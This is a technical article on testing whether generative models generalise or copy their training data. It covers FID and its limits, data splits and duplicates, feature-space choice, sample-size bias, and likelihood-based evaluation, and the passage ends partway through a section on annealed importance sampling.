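# Testing whether a generative model generalises: why a held-out test set is not enough, and the tests proposed instead

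## Why held-out validation does not carry over to generators

A generative model produces new examples of data such as images, text, sound or 3D shapes. Its developers treat the examples in a training set as independent draws from an underlying distribution (all photographs of dogs, say) and adjust the model until its outputs look like further draws from that distribution. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is trained against a second network that distinguishes its outputs from real data. An autoregressive model, the design behind most chatbots, produces its output one piece at a time. Many tests ignore these differences, and the word *generator* covers any such model considered as a source of samples.

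A generator can fail by memorising its training examples and reproducing them. These outputs look perfect because they are real data, but the model has made nothing new, and it may expose private or copyrighted material. Elsewhere in machine learning, the standard safeguard against memorisation is held-out validation, which means keeping some data out of training and testing the model on it afterwards. For generators, held-out validation is only a partial test for memorisation.

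### How the check works for a classifier

A classifier takes an input and returns a label. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (aeroplanes, cats, ships and so on), has 50,000 labelled training images and 10,000 labelled test images. Developers train a classifier on the training images and then count how often it names the right class for the test images. A lookup table that returns the stored label for any training image and guesses at random for everything else would score 100% on the training images and about 10% on the test images, and the 90-point gap would show that it does not generalise.

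Held-out validation works for a classifier because each unseen input comes with a right answer that does not depend on the model. A generator asked for a picture of a dog has no single right answer to match. A held-out photograph is one of an enormous number of acceptable outputs, and a good model may never produce it. A program that outputs randomly chosen training images is the generator's equivalent of a classifier that looks up memorised labels, but there is no held-out label for it to get wrong.

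The closest thing to a test score for a generator is the probability it gives to held-out data, but many generators do not supply one. A GAN, for example, yields samples but neither an exact nor an estimated probability for a given image (Bai, Raffel and Lin, 2021, *On Training Sample Memorization*). Diffusion models do have a denoising loss, the error they make when recovering clean data from noisy data, and anyone with access to the model can compute it on unseen images. But Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, note that a small denoising error on test images does not imply good and varied samples, and they consider it unclear how to measure a generator's ability to generalise at all. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025), the baseline model's shapes went from poor to good during training, but neither the training loss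 nor the validation loss reflected the improvement.

### Fidelity, coverage and novelty

A generator generalises when its samples behave like fresh draws from the source of the data. This involves three properties. *Fidelity* is how closely individual samples resemble real data. *Coverage* is how much of the real data's variety the samples span. *Novelty* is the absence of copies or near-copies of training examples among the samples.

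Papers differ slightly in their terminology. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, use the same three-way division but call the second property diversity. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, use only novelty and fidelity, and count accuracy about the whole distribution as part of fidelity. They also give the two extreme cases that make a single score risky: a model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty and no fidelity, and a model that copies its training set has high fidelity and no novelty.

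A generator's novelty has to be judged against fresh real data, which will sometimes lie very near the training data by chance. For example, two people can photograph the same model of car from the same angle. A good generator should produce such near matches about as often as real data do. *Copying* therefore means producing output that lies closer to the training data than fresh real data do. *Memorisation* is a wider term for a model's retention of particular training examples, whether or not it ever outputs them. Tests on samples can find copying but can miss memorisation that doesn't appear in the samples drawn.

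### Five generators on a circle

A toy case lets us compare the tests on the same numbers. The real data is uniform on a circle of length 100, and the training set is the ten points at positions 0, 10, 20, ..., 90. Five generators were trained on these points, not all successfully.

The fair sampler draws uniformly from the whole circle, which is the right answer. The copier picks one of the ten training points and repeats it. The near-copier picks a training point and shifts it by a random amount of at most 0.5 in either direction, every shift being equally likely. The half-coverage sampler draws uniformly from the stretch between 0 and 50 and never produces anything from the other half. The noise generator outputs points off the circle altogether, at distance 20 from all the data. (Such points exist once the circle sits in a space of three or more dimensions. The circle's radius is 15.9,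 and the point 12.1 above its centre is 20 away from every point on it.)

| Generator | Fidelity | Coverage | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sampler | yes | yes | yes |
| Copier | yes | ten points, spread all round | no |
| Near-copier | yes | ten short stretches, a tenth of the circle | no |
| Half-coverage sampler | yes | half | yes |
| Noise generator | no | no | yes |

Every sample from the first four generators is a possible real data point, so someone inspecting samples one at a time would reject only the noise generator.

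### Why a perfect fit means copying

Training adjusts a model to score well on the training set, so it is worth asking which model scores best of all. Take a model that gives probability $p(x)$ to each possible example, and score it by its average log-likelihood on $n$ distinct training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i)\;\le\;\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i)\Big)\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{n}$$

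The first step holds because the logarithm is concave, and the second because the probabilities of different examples cannot add up to more than 1. Both become equalities only when every training example has probability exactly $1/n$, which leaves no probability for anything else. This is the *empirical distribution*, and sampling from it only produces copies of training examples.

The problem is worse with continuous data, because a probability density has no upper limit. On the circle, the fair sampler has density 0.01 everywhere, so its log-likelihood is −4.61 nats per training point. The near-copier puts a tenth of its probability on a stretch of length 1 around each training point, which gives a density of 0.1 and a log-likelihood of −2.30, higher than the true distribution's on the training data. Reducing its largest shift from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the log-likelihood to 0, and further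 reductions raise it without limit.

Diffusion models can also reproduce their training data, for a different reason. Their training loss averages over random noise, so it cannot fall to zero, but it does have a minimum. Marion and Wu describe the model that attains this minimum, which represents the data as a mixture of Gaussians centred on the training points. Sampling from it produces near-exact copies of those points.

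A classifier, by contrast, can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well on new inputs, because a perfect fit fixes its answers only at the training inputs. Large neural networks often do this even when the training labels are noisy, which is called *benign overfitting*. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, proved that diffusion models cannot do the same in most practical settings, whatever the network's architecture, even though diffusion training is formally a regression problem. The perfect fit to the training set and the true solution are different targets, and a model near one is far from the other unless the two nearly coincide. More exactly, the sum of the model's expected errors against the two targets is at least half of a measure of the difference between the training and true distributions after noising,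 and that difference grows without limit as the noise goes to zero. For both errors to be small, the number of training examples has to grow exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, investigated why overfitting becomes harmful in diffusion models. In ordinary regression, each training input comes with one target. A diffusion model trains on each image many times with different noise, around 2,000 times for a standard CIFAR-10 model, so its training data form a cloud of noisy points around each image. Training still tends to pick a well-behaved solution, but one that approximates the empirical target. In a simplified model that they solved mathematically, overfitting was benign with one noise draw per example but began to turn harmful with two.

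In their experiments on small greyscale face images, large networks that stopped training early did better than any smaller network that trained to the end. In the simplified model, large models with a well-chosen penalty on large weights also did better than smaller models without a penalty. The results therefore do not imply that developers should prefer small models. A good generator has usually stopped short of its best possible training score, so developers have to decide where to stop. For a classifier, they would watch the gap between training and test performance. The obvious thing to try for a generator is the same gap, computed on samples.

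### Distances from the samples to the two sets

Since a single sample has no right answer, the usual approach is to compare a whole set of samples with a whole set of real data. The most common score for images is the *Fréchet inception distance* or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). To compute it, pass the generated images and the real images through a pretrained network (originally an image classifier called Inception), which turns each image into a vector of features. Then take the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each set of vectors:

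$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $g$ stands for generated and $r$ for real. Lower is better, and 0 means that the two sets have identical means and covariances.

On the circle, each point's coordinates can serve as its features. Ten evenly spaced points have the same mean and covariance as the whole circle, so with enough samples the fair sampler, the copier and the near-copier all get an FID of 0. The half-coverage sampler gets about 143 and the noise generator 400. These figures are the same whether the reference is the ten training points or a held-out set large enough to fill the circle evenly. FID detects missing coverage and poor fidelity well here, but it does not measure novelty, even with a held-out set.

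The circle is an extreme case because of its symmetry, but *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* gives a less extreme example. It draws training and test points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and compares two sets of generated points, one close to the training points and one that generalises. Both sets have almost the same Fréchet distance to the training set, around 0.11.

There is a general reason why a comparison of training distance with test distance goes wrong, and it needs only the triangle inequality. Let $d$ be any proper distance between sets of points, and write $G$ for the generated samples, $T$ for the training set and $H$ for the held-out set. Going from $G$ to $T$ directly is never longer than going by way of $H$, and the same is true with $T$ and $H$ swapped, so

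$$\lvert d(G,T) - d(G,H) \rvert \;\le\; d(T,H)$$

FID is a squared distance, so the inequality holds for its square root. The right-hand side depends only on the distance between the two sets of real data, which shrinks as the sets grow because both come from the same source. However much a model copies, the gap between its distances to the two sets cannot exceed this bound.

How tight is the limit? Consider the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance over which one has to move one set of points to turn it into the other. On the circle, the ten training points lie 2.5 from a held-out set that fills the circle. The fair sampler is 2.5 from the training set and 0 from the held-out set. For the copier it is the other way round, 0 and 2.5, and for the near-copier 0.25 and 2.25. With ten training points, then, this distance does separate the copier from the fair sampler, and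 the copier's gap is as large as the inequality allows. But the limit for $n$ evenly spaced training points is $25/n$. With a thousand of them it is 0.025, and an estimate from a finite number of samples will usually have a larger error than that. (Randomly placed points approach the full circle more slowly, though the distance still shrinks.)

So the gap between training-set and test-set FID can be meaningful in principle, but in practice it is small and can have causes other than overfitting. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) reports that its CIFAR-10 model has an FID of 3.17 against the training set, the standard comparison at the time, and 5.24 against the test set. The square roots of these figures are 1.78 and 2.29, and the triangle inequality allows their difference of 0.51 if the FID between the training and test sets is at least 0.26. CIFAR-10's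 test set is also only a fifth the size of its training set, and Jiralerspong and colleagues show that FID is noticeably higher with smaller reference sets, so a gap in this direction could arise without any copying.

### What happens to the distances while a model starts to copy

Marion and Wu tracked these quantities as models went from generating new images to copying training images. They trained U-Nets, a type of network common in image diffusion, on the first 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 images of the CIFAR-10 training set. They varied the network size from 3 million to 201 million parameters, along with the batch size and learning rate. They kept the training sets small because the number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of images, so a large dataset would have needed an impractical amount of training.

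During training they computed the denoising loss, the FID and a sliced Wasserstein distance (an average of Wasserstein distances along one-dimensional projections) on the training images and, separately, on a fixed set of 5,120 test images. They also measured copying directly, as the share of generated images whose cosine similarity to some training image was above 0.6 in a feature space designed for copy detection.

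Before running anything, they predicted from the existing literature that the training and test losses would fall together until memorisation set in and then diverge, and that the distances would follow the losses. In one run they describe in detail, with 2,048 images and 92 million parameters, the losses behaved roughly as predicted but the distances did not. The distances to the training images and to the test images differed little or not at all throughout, even while the model was switching to producing copies, so a developer watching for a gap between them would not have detected the memorisation.

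The test loss did diverge from the training loss, so held-out data were of some use. But Marion and Wu define the onset of memorisation as the moment when the two losses begin to diverge, so the test loss marks the onset by definition. The independent evidence is that the share of copies rises steadily from then on, though retraining experiments complicate even this, since copying can begin before the test loss reaches its minimum. The test loss is also a poor guide to how the images look, which is why practitioners prefer FID. The study is modest in scale, as Marion and Wu acknowledge, and FIDs from a few thousand reference images have a large upward bias, so I would put more weight on the lack of a gap in FID than on any individual value.

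The second surprise was a *double descent*, in which the distances to both the training set and the test set fell, rose, and then fell again. The usual explanation from supervised learning does not fit, because there the training error typically keeps falling and only the test error behaves this way. Marion and Wu checked whether the model was learning to handle different noise levels at different speeds, but found no meaningful pattern. They did not see the effect in similar experiments on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and they leave the mechanism as an open question. Urfin and colleagues found a double descent in the test loss as models get larger, but consider it a separate phenomenon. They place the peak in Marion and Wu's curves at the onset of memorisation. On that reading, the second fall looks like progress to anyone who selects models by FID, but it happens while the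 model is learning to copy.

Two other studies found similar bumps in FID. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) varies the number of training images instead of the training time. While the models memorise, FID falls as the training set grows, because a larger collection of copied images covers more of the distribution. Just after memorisation stops, FID rises to a local peak, where the samples are new but blurred, then falls again with more data. On this curve, a model that copies can have a better FID than one that does not. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports training runs on face images in which the outputs drift towards the most common features after the model has generalised and before it fully memorises. FID rose during this phase for the smaller of two models but not for the larger. This may be part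 of what Marion and Wu saw, but the connection is a guess.

FID does sometimes rise when a model copies its training data. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), the FID of a diffusion model trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images falls until memorisation begins, then gradually rises, with no second descent. The reference set is all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, training and test together. A model that only copies its 16,384 training images has less variety than that reference set, which raises its FID. The rise therefore reflects lower coverage, and it would be smaller for a model that copied from a larger training set.

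### The copier's score on the test set

Jiralerspong and colleagues give an extreme example of memorisation, a model called copycat that only outputs the CIFAR-10 training images. Its FID against the training set is 0, a perfect score. Computing FID against the test set instead raises the score above 0, but copycat still scored better than the best generative models of the time.

Training images are independent draws from the data source, and so are the outputs of a perfect generator. If a model copies its training set, outputting each image once, no score computed only from its outputs and the test images can distinguish it from a perfect generator, except by luck. The copier therefore scores better than real models, which are imperfect.

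A test for copying therefore has to use the training set as well. Jiralerspong and colleagues tried one such test, the difference between the training FID and the test FID. They took samples from a strong model and replaced more and more of them with altered copies of training images, using 10,000 reference images for each FID to keep the bias equal. The difference tended to move in the right direction, but it oscillated and stayed small. Copying changed it by far less than the gap of more than 60 between the FIDs of two versions of one GAN. The triangle inequality would lead one to expect a small difference. They proposed instead the feature likelihood divergence, a score that gets worse when samples are too close to training images.

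People exploit the weakness when they have something to gain. Bai and colleagues ran a public Kaggle contest in which 924 teams had to generate pictures of dogs from a training set of 20,579 real ones, with prize money for the top five. They expected cheating and had modified FID to penalise copies. When they read the code of the 1,000 best submissions, copying was still the most prominent form of cheating. Some entrants had submitted unchanged training images, and others had built GANs designed to memorise them.

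### What held-out data are still good for

Neither scoring a generator on held-out data alone nor taking the difference between two overall distances is a reliable test of generalisation. Held-out data are still needed, because they are the only direct measure of how close fresh real data lie to the training data, and a generator is copying when its samples lie closer than that. On the circle, held-out points lie 2.5 from the nearest training point on average. Without that figure, we could not tell whether a generator whose samples lie 0.25 away is copying.

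Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, state the principle in a form that supports an exact statistical test. A model that has not memorised may favour the kind of image in its training set, but it cannot favour the particular images it trained on over others drawn in the same way. Given the model's samples, swapping the labels "training" and "held-out" among the real images would therefore make no systematic difference. If the samples resemble the training images more than such relabelling can account for, the model depends on those particular images. Whether that dependence amounts to copying depends on the test statistic.

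All of this relies on the two sets differing only in whether the model trained on them. Majhi and Bagchi could guarantee this for their CIFAR-10 models by splitting one pool of images at random. For Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, no random split exists, so they had to use training images that the model had not memorised as the comparison set and assume that these matched the other set well enough.

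## Preparing the data and the feature space

Evaluators often lack some of the data needed for a full test for copying. For example, someone who can only request images from a commercial service can judge whether the images look real but not whether they are copies.

| What the evaluator has | Tests it allows | What the tests miss |
|---|---|---|
| Samples only | Judging realism by eye; measuring variety among the samples | Copying; coverage of the real data |
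| Samples and the training set | FID; finding the nearest training example to each sample | Whether close matches are more common than chance would produce |
| Samples and a held-out set | FID and other measures of fidelity and coverage | Copying |
| Samples, training set and held-out set | Comparing how close samples and held-out data lie to the training data; scores that combine quality and copying | Memorisation that does not appear in the samples |
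| Probabilities or losses, with both sets | Comparing log-likelihood or denoising loss on training and held-out data | How the samples look |
| The means to retrain | Training on different parts of the data, or on data from a known distribution | Flaws that all the retrained models share |

### Splitting the data

Most tests have settings, such as the distance below which a sample counts as a copy, or a *bandwidth*, the width of the bell curves that turn a set of points into a smooth density. If an evaluator tries several settings and reports the best score on the held-out set, that score is too good because, like a training score, it is measured on data already used for fitting. Evaluators therefore usually divide the real data into three parts, one to train the model, one to tune the test (the validation split) and one to compute the final score.

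Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025), in *LCMem*, compared their detector of memorised images with 26 others. For each detector, they used a validation split to set a threshold that would wrongly flag 5% of new images, then applied the same threshold to the test split. Such a threshold is only valid for a training set of about the same size, because a new image is more likely to have a close match in a larger collection.

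Some scores use the training data on purpose. The feature likelihood divergence of Jiralerspong and colleagues centres a Gaussian on each generated sample and tunes the bandwidths on the training data. A sample that coincides with a training example gets a very narrow Gaussian, which adds almost nothing to the likelihood of the held-out data, so copying makes the model's score worse.

### Duplicates across the splits

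If a collection holds several versions of the same picture, a random split can put some in the training set and others in the test set. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for such cases in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They trained a small network on the training images and used its features to find the nearest training image to each test image. One annotator then went through the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 in a row that were plainly different.

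In CIFAR-10, 286 of the 10,000 test images had a duplicate in the training set, and in CIFAR-100, 891 did. Most pairs came from the same camera shot but differed in colour balance, position or scale, so a search for identical pixels would have missed them. Barz and Denzler cite another count that put the CIFAR-10 figure at 8%, so the figure depends heavily on what counts as a duplicate.

Duplicates inflate a classifier's test score. One network misclassified none of the duplicated CIFAR-10 images but 5.3% of the whole test set. When the model is a generator, duplicates distort the baseline used to detect copying. Suppose an evaluator flags any sample that lies closer to the training data than 95% of held-out points do. On the circle, the distance from a fresh point to the nearest training point is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5, so the cut-off is 0.25 and the test flags half of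 the near-copier's samples. If 2.86% of the held-out points duplicate training points, as in CIFAR-10, the cut-off drops to 0.11 and the test flags only 22%. At the CIFAR-100 rate, the cut-off is 0 and the test flags nothing, not even the copier's exact repeats.

Several records of one person cause the same trouble. Medical collections often hold many X-rays of one patient, and a split by image puts some patients in both sets. The held-out images then resemble the training images more than a new patient's would, and a generator that reproduces a training patient looks normal by comparison. The evaluator can avoid this by assigning whole patients to one set or the other. (In text, the equivalent problem goes by the name of contamination.)

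Removing duplicates requires a similarity measure only slightly looser than pixel identity. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes a search for copies of CIFAR test images in the 80 million web images that CIFAR was drawn from. The procedure removed every image within a small pixel distance of a test image, and removed more distant images only if two perceptual measures agreed. It removed about 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images. An earlier definition of near-duplicate would have marked nearly 14 million images as duplicates of 10,000 test images.

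*MONET* (2026), which documents a large text-to-image dataset, combines two filters for duplicate images. The first uses a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of an image's coarse structure. The second uses copy-detection features, which also catch flips, large crops and colour shifts, and it removed a further 5.22 million images. It also made some mistakes, for example on images built from a common template.

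A held-out set can also be too far from the training data. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are also in its training set, and that the two sets differ in content. ImageNet's makers collected the validation images up to three years after the training images. The "canoe" class has many canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set, and 34 of the 50 validation images of planetariums show the same building in Buenos Aires. A shift like this puts held-out images further from the training set than new samples from the training distribution would be, so a generator that has copied nothing can appear to have copied because its outputs are closer.

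### What different features respond to

Pixel distance is a poor guide to resemblance. If an image of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel black, so the shifted image is as far from the original as any image can be. A plain mid-grey image is only half as far away. Real photographs are smoother than this, but fine texture has the same effect. Most tests therefore measure distance in a neural network's feature space, and which differences count depends on the network chosen.

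Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, made heatmaps of the image regions that most affect the Fréchet distance (the FID formula applied to any network's features). With Inception, which was trained to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the important regions in portraits were usually outside the face, and in bedrooms they were a single object. With DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images without class labels, the heatmaps usually covered the main objects and the whole structure of the scene. With CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, they focused mostly on a few main objects.

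*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced SSCD, a network trained to give an image and its edited versions nearly the same vector. The edits include blur, rotation, added text, emoji and JPEG compression. Two images count as copies only if they come from the same original picture, so two photographs of one building do not. Another term in the training objective pushes the vectors of different images apart. Giving this term more weight improved copy detection but worsened ImageNet classification. A feature space that is good for finding copies is therefore not necessarily good for judging content, and an evaluator may need a separate space for each task.

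*Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance* (2025) computes the same generalisation score for networks of several sizes, using each of five image representations, including raw pixels. The networks' scores differed most with DINOv2 and least with SSCD. The paper's explanation is that all the networks had learned colour and rough structure, to which SSCD is more sensitive, but only the larger ones had learned the fine detail that DINOv2 captures.

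SSCD also has limits as a copy detector. In tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, it separated degraded copies from unrelated images almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.996, where 1 is perfect). Yet at the threshold that wrongly flags 5% of new images, it found only 48.7% of the copies, because the threshold has to allow for the closest match in the whole training set. No detector trained without identity labels was good at recognising a different picture of the same person. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) adds that SSCD can miss fine differences in layout or style, and that its scores for the best few matches are often too close together to set a clear cut-off. That paper promotes a rival detector and supports these criticisms with an example query.

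### The comparison with human judgement

Stein and colleagues also ran what was then the largest human study of generated images. They tested 41 generators on four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces (FFHQ) and bedrooms (LSUN). At least 25 people judged each generator, and the 1,036 participants gave more than 207,000 responses in total. Each participant did 40 practice trials and then 200 test trials. In each trial they saw one image, which was real half the time, said whether it was real or fake, and then learned the answer. A generator's score was the share of wrong answers, which would be 50% if people could not tell its images from real ones.

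Diffusion models fooled people most often on every dataset except faces, where they did about as well as GANs. Yet GANs often had better FID scores. Differences in variety did not explain this mismatch, and Stein and colleagues recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2 in all image metrics.

*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026) gives the correlation between each distance and human error on the same benchmark. A good distance should be low when people make many mistakes, so the ideal correlation is −1. The last column shows CMMD, which compares CLIP features without assuming that means and covariances describe them fully.

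| Dataset | Inception (FID) | DINOv2 | CLIP (CMMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.96 | −0.98 | −0.96 |
| ImageNet | 0.37 | −0.76 | −0.67 |
| LSUN Bedroom | −0.15 | −0.93 | −0.98 |
| FFHQ faces | −0.61 | −0.50 | −0.20 |

On ImageNet, FID tended to favour the generators that people found less realistic. DINOv2 is the better choice overall but not on faces, and with only 7 to 13 generators per dataset, a single generator can change a result considerably. The study measured only realism, so agreement with its results is not evidence that a feature space detects copies well.

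Developers can also train a generator to minimise the metric used to judge it. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet generator to minimise the Fréchet distance directly. Training on Inception features cut its FID from 3.31 to 0.81, well below the 1.68 of real validation images. But in the feature space of SigLIP, a network trained on images and captions, the same model was still 26 times as far from the training set as the validation images were. Training on DINOv2 features instead worsened FID to 4.89 but improved the average over six feature spaces. People still preferred real images to those of the best model in the study.

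*AdvFD* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which adding one learned pattern to a generator's images lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 even though the pattern left visible artefacts.

An evaluator should use at least one feature space that played no part in building the generator. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) does this for a model that generates images in a space built on DINOv2 features, treating CMMD as the more independent measure. In *PALATE*, Dziarmaga, Kądziołka and colleagues (2025) chose the newer DINOv3 for a score that includes a measure of copying. They rejected CLIP because it separates attributes such as colour and shape poorly, and a test for copying has to detect such small differences.

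### Sample size

FID computed from a finite number of samples is too high on average. The estimated means and covariances contain random errors, and because FID is a distance, these errors add to it instead of cancelling out. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that for $N$ samples

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_N] \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

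where $K$ depends on the generator. The circle shows why. The error in the mean alone adds the variance of the samples divided by $N$, which is $253/N$ for the fair sampler and $151/N$ for the half-coverage sampler. The generator with less variety gets the smaller penalty. Fixing $N$ therefore does not make a comparison fair, and Chong and Forsyth found two GANs of identical design whose order reversed as $N$ changed. Their remedy is to compute FID at several sample sizes, plot it against $1/N$, and extend the fitted line to $1/N = 0$.

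Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in *The Fault in Our Metrics* that provides a clean check on the formula, although it had another purpose. They treated random subsets of ImageNet's training images as generated images and compared them with the full training set. FID was 4.13 for 10,000 images, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. Multiplying each FID by its sample size gives between 41,000 and 42,500, as expected from the formula when the true distance is 0.

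Yang and colleagues measured a score of 1.68 for the 50,000 validation images, about twice that of a training subset of the same size. Sample size cannot explain the difference. The shift between ImageNet's training and validation sets probably explains some of it, and differences in image processing may explain the rest.

FID also depends on the number of real images, so CIFAR-10's smaller test set can give a higher FID than its training set even if the model has copied nothing. Drawing 10,000 training images at random, to match the test set, and using the same generated samples for both comparisons removes this bias. FID remains a poor test for copying even then, as *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) also found.

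Comparing nearest-neighbour distances to two sets also requires the sets to be the same size. On the circle, the fair sampler's samples lie an average of 2.5 from the nearest of ten evenly spaced points, but only 0.5 from the nearest of fifty. An evaluator who compared their distances to a training set of fifty and a held-out set of ten would wrongly conclude that the sampler copies. The effect shrinks as the dimension of the data grows (in 20 dimensions, five times as many points bring the nearest one only about 8% closer), but the effect of copying can also be small. Measuring how far the samples and the held-out points each lie from the same training set avoids the problem.

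All the images should go through the same processing code. Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, describes work showing that common software libraries resize images differently, which can change FID substantially. Stein and colleagues found that switching the resizing filter changed one GAN's FID on faces by 1.0, more than the gap between the best (2.11) and third-best (2.89) generators they tested on that dataset.

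## Measuring likelihood and loss on held-out data

FID and similar distances work from samples alone, so their values depend on the feature space and the number of samples. Some generators assign a probability to any image, which allows a more direct test, averaging the log-likelihoods of the held-out images. This requires no generated samples or pretrained network.

### What the score estimates

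Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of the data and $p$ the model's distribution. With enough held-out examples, the average of $\log p(x)$ approaches its expected value under $p^*$. That value is tied to the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a model is from the truth:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}\big[\log p^*(x)-\log p(x)\big]=-H(p^*)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}\big[\log p(x)\big]$$

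The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. $H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the data, which measures how spread out they are. The entropy does not depend on the model, so if one model's average log-likelihood on a large held-out set is 10 nats higher than another's, its divergence from the truth is 10 nats smaller.

The entropy on the circle is ln 100, or 4.61 nats. The fair sampler scores −4.61 on held-out points, so its divergence is 0. A sampler that draws 90% of its points from one half of the circle and 10% from the other scores −5.12, so its divergence is 0.51. Nobody knows the entropy of photographs, so for them the score can rank models but not measure how far the best one is from perfect.

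The divergence averages over real data, so it heavily penalises a model for giving very little probability to things that occur, and much less for spreading some probability over things that never occur. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) illustrated this in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* by fitting a single round Gaussian to data that formed several clusters. Maximising the likelihood gave a wide Gaussian that covered all the clusters and the empty space between them. Two other training criteria, one related to the GAN objective, gave a narrow Gaussian that fitted only one cluster.

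Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a continuous model can reach an arbitrarily high density, even on test images, by placing a narrow spike on each whole number. Evaluators prevent this by adding random noise between 0 and 1 to every value. Theis and colleagues show that the resulting score is never higher than the log-likelihood of a matching model over whole numbers. The negative of that log-likelihood, in base 2, is the number of bits an ideal compressor built on the model would need to store the image. Dividing by the number of values in the image (32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for CIFAR-10) gives *bits per dimension*. Lower is better, and a model that treats all pixel values as equally likely scores 8.

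### Exact likelihoods and bounds

Autoregressive models give the likelihood exactly, because they assign a probability to each piece of an example given the earlier ones. The log-likelihood is the sum

$$\log p(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

(The negative of this sum, averaged over the pieces, is the cross-entropy that developers of language models report.)

*Flows* also give it exactly. A flow is a network $f$ that turns an image into a vector of simple random noise and that can run backwards to turn noise into an image. Its log-likelihood is

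$$\log p(x)=\log p_0(f(x))+\log\left|\det J_f(x)\right|$$

Here $p_0$ is the density of the noise and $J_f$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. The second term corrects for stretching. If $f$ expands the neighbourhood of an image to ten times its volume, the model assigns ten times as much probability to that neighbourhood, so the density there is ten times higher. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a small version of the flow Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured 3.386 bits per dimension on the training images and 3.464 on the test images. Summed over all the dimensions of an image, the difference is 166 nats.

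Other models give only a bound. A *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, draws a random code $z$ from a simple distribution $p(z)$ (the prior) and passes it through a decoder network to make an image. The likelihood of an image is an integral over all the codes that could have produced it, which is too hard to compute. The VAE therefore trains a second network, the encoder, to propose likely codes $q(z\mid x)$ for each image, and uses the inequality

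$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The bound is only as tight as the encoder is good, and an encoder can overfit too.

For diffusion models, the denoising loss plays a similar role. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) explain in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* that, with a suitable weighting of the noise levels, the loss on held-out data is an upper bound on the KL divergence, up to a constant. The simplified loss that most developers minimise weights the levels differently, so it isn't strictly this bound. Diffusion models can also yield a likelihood through an equivalent flow, but this takes more computation.

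### Annealed importance sampling

A GAN has a decoder but no encoder. Its outputs also fill only a thin surface in the space of all images, so almost every real image has a density of zero. The usual remedy is to assume that the model adds a little Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to each output. The likelihood $p_\sigma(x)$ is then the average, over codes drawn from the prior, of the density at $x$ of a Gaussian centred on the decoder's output.

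Estimating this average by drawing codes at random works badly. Nearly all codes lead to images that look nothing like $x$, and the few that matter hardly ever come up. *Annealed importance sampling*, which Neal (1998) introduced in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, moves from the prior to the relevant codes in many small steps. For one held-out image $x$, the procedure is:

1. Choose a series of numbers $\beta_1=0<\beta_2<\dots<\beta_T=1$. Each one defines a distribution over codes proportional to $p(z)\,p_\sigma(x\mid z)^{\beta_t}$. The first is the prior, and the last contains only codes that explain $x$ well.
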